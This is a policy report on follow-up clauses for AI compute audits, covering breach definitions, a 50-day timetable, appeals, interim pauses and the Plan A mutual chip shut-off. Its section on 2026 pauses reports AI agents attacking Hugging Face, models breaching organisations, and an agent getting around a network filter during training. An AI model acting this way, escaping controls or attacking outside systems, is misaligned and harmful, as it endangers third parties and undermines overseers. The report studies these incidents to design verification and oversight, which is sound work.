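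Export controls both help and hinder a future audit. Suppliers will have to keep records of who rents large amounts of computing power abroad, which an auditor could use. But the controls also push China towards chips that no American company can trace. The Straits Times reported Bessent as saying that China had ordered few H200s, the best Nvidia chip it can buy under licence, as it tried to develop its own. Chips that China makes instead of importing are harder to audit, because imports are the best-documented part of the chip balance and domestic production is the worst-documented.

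### A firm's options after a bad report

After a bad report on itself, a firm can pause, dispute the finding, change its auditor, move the work elsewhere or speed up. It can't bomb a competitor's data centre or deny the competitor chips.

Even a short pause in training is expensive. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, leaving 20,000 of them idle for two weeks costs $13.4 million, not counting any product delay. The maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, so a firm that compared only these two figures would keep training.

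A developer can dispute an alarm in good faith, because alarms are often false. Disputing it also gives the developer more time to train if nothing stops the run in the meantime. Northmere, the fictional company in the earlier example, could insist for months that its second model was part of the declared run.

A company can easily change its auditor if it chose the auditor itself, as under the White House Accord. In the United States, a listed company that replaces its financial auditor must disclose the change within four business days, along with certain disagreements with the auditor, so investors know to ask questions. The published terms of the Accord contain nothing similar.

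If the mandate covers only particular sites, moving the work can help a developer avoid scrutiny. The developer could end a suspicious training run in one data centre and continue from the last checkpoint on rented chips abroad. The auditor at the first site would see the chips go idle, as they would if the developer had complied. A mandate that covers the developer and its models across sites would make this much harder.

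Suppose two competing firms have agreed to stay below a limit, and the auditor reports that one has exceeded it. If nothing happens to the violator, the other firm learns that the limit holds back only firms that comply, and it may decide to race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models why fear of disaster may not prevent this. In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the value of winning exceeds:

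*V* = (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π

Here π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the attacker's loss from the strike itself. With *I* = 10 and π = 0.5, the threshold is 120 if *D* is 100 and 1,020 if *D* is 1,000, so more destructive weapons make striking first less attractive. In the model's AI race, *D* drops out of the equation because a rival's system could cause the same catastrophe even if a player waits. Even a much worse catastrophe therefore gives that player no extra reason to hold back.

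That result depends on the assumption that waiting changes nothing. A procedure that reliably stopped the rival would make the patient player safer, and fear of disaster would again be a reason to wait. The model therefore describes firms or states well only when they have no way to enforce a limit, such as an effective follow-up clause.

### The pauses and pledges of 2026

AI companies took several unilateral steps in 2026, some towards restraint and some away from it.

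| Step | What came before it | Did an outside audit finding cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its unconditional pledge to pause (February) | A rewrite of its safety policy, with concern about competitors | No |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks (announced in August) | An attack by its AI agents on another company | No, though the victim revealed the attack |
| Anthropic pauses its riskier training environments (announced in August) | Its own disclosure that its models had breached three organisations | No |
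| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models (September) | An agent's evasion of network controls during training | No |
| OpenAI matches Anthropic's pledge on embedded evaluators (September) | Anthropic's pledge | No |

Anthropic had promised to stop developing more capable models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a new version of its policy, which took effect on 24 February, removed that promise. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The new policy follows the logic of the race model, and Anthropic adopted it without an audit report on any developer. A report that a competitor had nearly caught up would remove the condition under which Anthropic might pause.

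OpenAI's first pause followed a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Outside evidence mattered here, but it came from the victim. METR did not publish its independent investigation until 26 August, after the announcement. OpenAI restarted its largest planned reinforcement learning run two days later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

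Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. It wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's September pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government websites. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to something a model did, and no auditor had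 issued a finding.

These pauses are evidence that companies sometimes hold back even without a follow-up clause. Both companies gave up training time although no law set a deadline. But both had just suffered public embarrassments and could expect customers and politicians to punish another one. Each also decided for itself how long to stop and what would count as fixed. An undeclared run found by an auditor would be a harder test, because the run would have no victim and the company could plausibly deny it.

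The pledges on evaluators show that unilateral steps can also spread. On 12 September, Amodei called for evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). A company gives up little by matching this pledge, because evaluators can watch a training run without slowing it. Coordination on pace would require companies to give up much more, and no company can achieve it alone. Three days after Amodei's proposal, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

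## Writing follow-up steps that can be carried out

A follow-up clause sets out what happens between an auditor's finding and the end of the case. In most of the choices involved in writing one, drafters weigh speed against the risk of punishing an honest developer.

### Defining a breach and choosing the response

The drafters can list breaches in advance or let a council judge each case. A list is faster, and a violator's allies will find it harder to excuse a listed breach. But a developer can stay just below any numerical limit in the list, and nobody can list training methods that don't exist yet. A sensible compromise would be a short list of measurable breaches, such as an undeclared run above the limit or two days of refused access, with a slower procedure for everything else.

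The response to a finding can be automatic or depend on a decision. If it is automatic, no government has to make an accusation and no council can delay it. But in the earlier example, about half of single alarms were false, so an automatic fine would hit about as many honest parties as violators. An automatic duty to stop deleting records would put almost no burden on the honest ones. It therefore makes sense to automate the steps that impose little burden and are easy to reverse, and leave penalties to a council or a court.

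The time allowed for correction should depend on the fault, from perhaps two months for a faulty monitoring system to none for a forbidden training run.

The responses could match the four findings like this:

| Finding | Response | Who decides | What closes the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | The developer corrects small errors in its declaration | The auditor | The published report |
| Inconsistent | The developer keeps all records and explains the gap, and may have to pause the disputed work | The auditor at first, then the council | A new finding |
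| Unable to verify | After a refusal, the operator switches off the chips in question. After an innocent loss of evidence, the auditor adds monitoring | The auditor | Access or replacement evidence |
| In breach | The developer stops the run, hands over the checkpoints and corrects the fault by a set date | The council | A second inspection |

A developer should face no penalty if the auditor could not verify something because the mandate is too narrow.

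### A 50-day timetable

Suppose Northmere, the fictional company in the model report, is partway through its declared run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 20,000 H100s. The auditor notices that the site is using more electricity than the declared work requires. The last column of this timetable shows how much training the site could do by each date if nobody stopped it.

| Day | Step | Possible training compute |
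|---|---|---|
| 0 | The auditor notifies Northmere, which must stop deleting records | 0 |
| 2 | Northmere hands over job logs and chip counters | 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 7 | Northmere explains the gap in writing | 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 12 | The auditor re-runs segments and sends a draft finding | 8.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 17 | After Northmere's reply, the auditor sends its finding to every party | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
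| 24 | The council rules on a breach and orders a correction | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 38 | Northmere completes the correction | 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 45 | A second inspection checks it | 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 50 | The council closes the case or refers it to governments | 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The run takes 146 days, so a case that opens in the first 96 days would end before the run does. If the auditor reports every quarter, a discrepancy from the first day might not be reported until day 90. The case would then close on day 140, only six days before Northmere finishes its model.

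The timetable is too slow for larger sites. With 100,000 H100s, the same run takes 29 days, so it would be over before the correction was due. A site the size of Colossus 2 could finish in about 47 hours, before Northmere had to hand over its logs. The original 20,000 chips would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 35 hours. No realistic deadline is short enough for these cases, so the clause needs interim measures that take effect while the auditor is investigating.

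*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, a 2025 paper, recommends setting risk thresholds in advance beyond which development must halt. Technical staff and leaders could also call an emergency pause. An audit could use a similar threshold, pausing a site on day 0 if it could reach the compute limit before the council rules on day 24. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, this would apply to sites with more than about 122,000 H100s, and under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, to sites with more than about 1,200. Smaller sites would pause only if their logs did not arrive or contradicted the declaration.

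A developer can resume a paused run from the last checkpoint, but at the earlier price of $2 an hour per H100, idling Northmere's chips from day 2 to day 24 would cost about $21 million. The mandate could compensate developers whose declarations turn out to be correct. It could also let the run continue while the auditor holds the checkpoints under seal, so that the developer can't use or release the model. That would cost less, but it wouldn't protect anyone if the developer had already copied an earlier checkpoint or if the model were dangerous during training.

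### Second inspections, appeals and vetoes

The team that made the first inspection knows the site and can return quickly. A new team would need longer but would have less reason to defend the original conclusion. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* separates capturing evidence from evaluating it, which makes using a new team more practical. The second team could examine the same evidence as the first, without relying on whatever the developer still has.

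*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes using network taps to record hashes of all the data entering and leaving a data centre. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have it checked in a secure facility. This works only if the operator still has the data. With quarterly audits and a 30-day storage rule like Northmere's, two-thirds of the quarter's data could be gone before the auditor asked for it. The mandate should require operators to keep the data for at least one reporting period plus the length of a case.

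A second inspection must also test something inspectors can observe. They can confirm that a site's chips have stopped or are doing different work, but not that a forbidden model is permanently gone. If Northmere had trained such a model, the council might therefore also require monitoring of any chips the company could use to run it.

An appeal should be about the evidence or the auditor's procedure, and a pause should continue while the appeal is heard. In the timetable above, Northmere could have three days after the council's ruling to appeal, and a technical panel could have ten more to decide, so the decision would come on day 37. The clause also has to cover what happens if nobody is available to hear the appeal. The World Trade Organization's appeals body stopped taking new cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of members. A government that lost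 a case could then appeal and leave it undecided. To avoid this, the original finding could stand whenever the panel misses its deadline.

If the correction fails, the case goes to a political body, and the drafters must decide whether its members have a veto. If they do, the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose could easily deadlock. The drafters could instead let a response take effect unless the council votes to stop it. This rule worked in the 2015 Iran deal in the narrow sense that sanctions did return. But in a council of two, the accuser would never vote to stop the response, so every accusation would succeed.

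A third member could break the tie, though neither country is likely to let an outsider decide whether it faces sanctions. They might accept an outsider's vote on a smaller question, such as whether to extend a pause by 30 days. The two countries could instead agree that the council can act only after the auditor issues a finding of "inconsistent" or reports that it was refused access. An accusation without evidence would then have no effect, and neither government could use its veto to lift an interim pause.

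### Mutual shut-off in Plan A

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, released on 9 July 2026 according to Axios' *First look* (2026), relies on measures that the United States and China would agree on and install before any dispute. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

The two countries would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace the existing ones. They would move the chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that the two countries could find 98.5% of existing chips this way. Each country would regulate its own companies, under a shared ceiling on AI capabilities that both would raise at the same rate. Eventually, cryptographic software in the data centres would let either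 government halt the chips at any time, according to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, another post on that blog.

The plan also prepares for the agreement's collapse. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would build its own in Canada. A co-author explains in *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* that American troops could not defend a site in Mongolia against China, but American operators could destroy the chips as they left, so China would gain nothing by seizing the site. Each country would also keep a smaller, agreed stock of chips in "cold storage", in proportion to the balance before the deal. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, treats it as a version of MAIM, the deterrence by sabotage described earlier.

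These measures would make the threat more believable than ordinary sabotage does. An attacker would not have to find the right target or get past its defences, and destroying chips on the spot might not require bombing. The switch could also serve as the interim pause in a follow-up clause, since an inspector wouldn't have to rely on the operator to obey an order. The equipment seems affordable. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, says the verification hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars at first and add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

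The plan needs this protection partly because it allows the number of chips to keep growing. More compute would let developers use safer but less efficient methods, and chips are easier to guard than algorithms. But Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that total compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, which would make a breakdown far more dangerous. If developers could use the same share of total compute just as efficiently, Northmere's 146-day run would take a day and a half in 2033 and about 21 minutes in 2040. By 2040, a follow-up clause would be useless without a switch that works immediately.

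### Objections to the shut-off

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an essay on GreaterWrong, objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes short of destroying the chips. Its example is an episode in the scenario where a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think the research is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until both agree to a ban. The essay argues that governments sign agreements to limit this kind of bargaining, as the WTO's dispute system is supposed to do, and that they would hesitate to put their economies at a rival's mercy without rules for settling disputes.

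One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal, but that research transparency and mutual shut-off would improve on the present situation even without one. That may be true once the deal exists, but the reply doesn't address the critic's stronger point, which is about whether anyone would sign it. A timetable like Northmere's could fill part of the gap, because it puts several smaller steps between a complaint and the loss of the chips. It would help less with the dispute in the scenario, where nobody has hidden anything and the governments disagree about whether the research is safe.

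The critic also compares the plan with nuclear deterrence. Radar can detect a missile launch, but experts might disagree for weeks about whether an AI project has become dangerous. An auditor's finding that a run exceeded a compute limit would be clearer than those experts' judgments but less clear than a radar track. How well it indicated danger would depend on how well compute does.

Either government could also misuse the switch. If a complete halt cost the United States 8% of its output and China 3%, China might use the switch during an unrelated dispute. The agreed stocks of chips would restore the old balance of compute, but they would not restore the businesses that had come to depend on the other chips. Requiring both governments to approve a halt would prevent this misuse, but the accused government could then keep its chips running by refusing.

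A time limit on halts might be a reasonable compromise. Either government could halt one site for three days, after which the chips would restart unless the auditor had found a discrepancy. A mistaken halt of 20,000 H100s would cost about $2.9 million. The agreement would also need to limit the number of halts, because otherwise a government could order one every few days.

Critics also worry about surveillance. According to *Is it Actually a Deal?*, governments could read most AI traffic through taps on optical cables. The plan protects some customers through "zero data retention", under which providers don't store their queries. But *Is it Actually a Deal?* reports caps of 100,000 H100-equivalents with full protection, 100 million with partial protection and 100 billion with none. If every category were full, only about one chip in a thousand would have any protection, and the critique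 adds that nothing would stop a government from dropping even that.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares the proposed rules to American rules on addictive medicines, under which manufacturers and pharmacies register and accept inspections. People would not need a licence for a laptop or phone. By the plan's estimate, someone would have to link 5–10% of the world's phones and computers to train one frontier model. This is a good answer to fears about registration, but the critic is mainly worried about what the taps can read. The author who replied said the plan would still work with far more zero-retention use, and argued that governments and companies would have even more opportunity for surveillance without a deal. If the plan would still work with that change, the negotiators should accept it, because an audit of training compute has little need for customers'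 conversations.

Distrust of China is another obstacle. NIPP (2026), a paper from an American defence think tank, argues that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to prevent others from enforcing them. Plan A is meant to work even if that is true, since the United States could halt Chinese chips without Beijing's help. But China would first have to install the switches, and it may not believe it needs the deal. The critic points out that China leads in many other industries and might expect to catch up in AI.

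Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the AI 2040 team's own estimates of a 3–15% chance that the plan happens and a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. The interview summary gives 5–20% for the plan or something like it. Friedman objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't assume the political change the policy depends on.

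### When the mandate expires

If the auditor's mandate covers only one report, a developer can avoid making corrections. For example, if the auditor orders a correction within 60 days but its mandate ends in 30, the developer can wait for the mandate to expire. At a minimum, the mandate should continue for any open case until the council closes it.

A standing schedule also changes the incentive to cheat in the first place. Suppose an agreement is worth *B* a year to a party and survives each year with probability *q*. A party that cheats gains *G* once, and with probability *d* the auditor catches it and the agreement ends. Leaving aside any other penalty, the party does better by complying when:

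*G* < *d* × *B* × *q* / (1 − *q*)

A 48% chance of failure over ten years corresponds to a *q* of about 94%. If *d* is 30%, the party complies unless cheating is worth more than about 4.4 years of the agreement. If members must renew the mandate every year, with a 50% chance of renewal, that threshold falls to about four months. If the mandate ends after one report, the party has no future benefit to lose.

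Regular reports can't deter a government that expects superintelligence to give it permanent dominance, because it would value *G* far above any number of years of cooperation. The schedule should also leave room for surprise checks. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes reports at regular intervals, when training compute passes set thresholds, and when developers detect worrying capabilities. Thresholds suit large sites better than dates do. A report after every 10²⁵ FLOP would come about every 15 days from Northmere's site, and every five hours from one the size of Colossus 2, where only automated reports would be practical.

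An expiry date does have advantages. Governments may accept a two-year trial when they would refuse a permanent inspectorate, and they could let the mandate expire if the agency abused its powers. A review every two years would provide much the same benefits, and the audit would continue under its existing mandate if negotiations failed.

### Preparing verification without agreeing to limits

Governments can prepare for verification before they decide whether to impose limits. On 6 August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, published *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, which makes 23 recommendations to the United States. They were responding to a July letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research.

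Fist and colleagues are not sure that pacing would do more good than harm, so they looked for measures that would be cheap or useful even if the risks never appeared, and that would not put cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage. They want the government to speed up work on verification technology, track sales of American chips, and use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures and develop joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities. If pacing became necessary, the government would set thresholds for severe risk and encourage companies that crossed them to move resources away from the most dangerous research.

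These measures could begin while the two governments still disagree about limits. Starting early would also shorten the wait later, since an agreement signed in a crisis would be of little use if the monitoring equipment took two years to develop. But without a limit there is nothing to breach, so the recommendations would offer no guidance on how to respond to a bad report. The recommendations also include extending the American lead over China, partly to gain leverage in negotiations, so Chinese officials might reasonably wonder whether the verification work was meant to produce an agreement or to learn about their data centres.

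MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would limit the dialogue even further, to an exchange of technical practices on shared risks such as cyberattacks, and would avoid anything like an arms control negotiation. That might keep the talks going, but each country would have to prepare for verification on its own.

The two governments could meanwhile rehearse a follow-up clause without accepting a limit. Engineers from both sides could invent a discrepancy at a small test site and work through the timetable from the first notice to the second inspection. If handing over the logs took nine days instead of two, the drafters would find out before a real case arose.

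### Early signs of failure

A follow-up clause can fail long before anyone openly refuses to comply. The table lists early signs of failure that an outside observer, or at least a council member, could notice.

| Clause | How it fails | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of breach | The developer argues that the mandate doesn't cover the run | Disputes about scope delay the checks |
| Automatic response | Staff avoid the finding that would trigger it | "Inconsistent" in drafts becomes "unable to verify" in final reports |
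| Time to correct | The council keeps granting extensions | A date passes without a written reason |
| Interim pause | The order comes late or the operator ignores it | The site's electricity use doesn't fall |
| Second inspection | The developer narrows access | Inspectors see fewer rooms, records or staff than before |
| Appeal | Nobody can hear the case | Seats on the panel stay empty |
| Referral | A veto or repeated delay blocks a decision | The case moves from one meeting's agenda to the next |
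| Publication | Governments keep the report to themselves | The gap between completion and release grows |
| Renewal | The mandate lapses with cases open | The auditor has no budget beyond the expiry date |

Any of these signs can have an innocent cause. A new auditor will probably miss some dates because it is short-staffed, and a host may close a room for safety reasons. Several signs in the same case, or the same sign in report after report, would be more worrying.

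The auditor could make delays visible by publishing a list of deadlines and the dates each party met them. The list could leave out sites and technical details, so it would reveal little even when the report was secret. The companies in the White House Accord could start one now, using the dates already set for hiring auditors and holding committee meetings.
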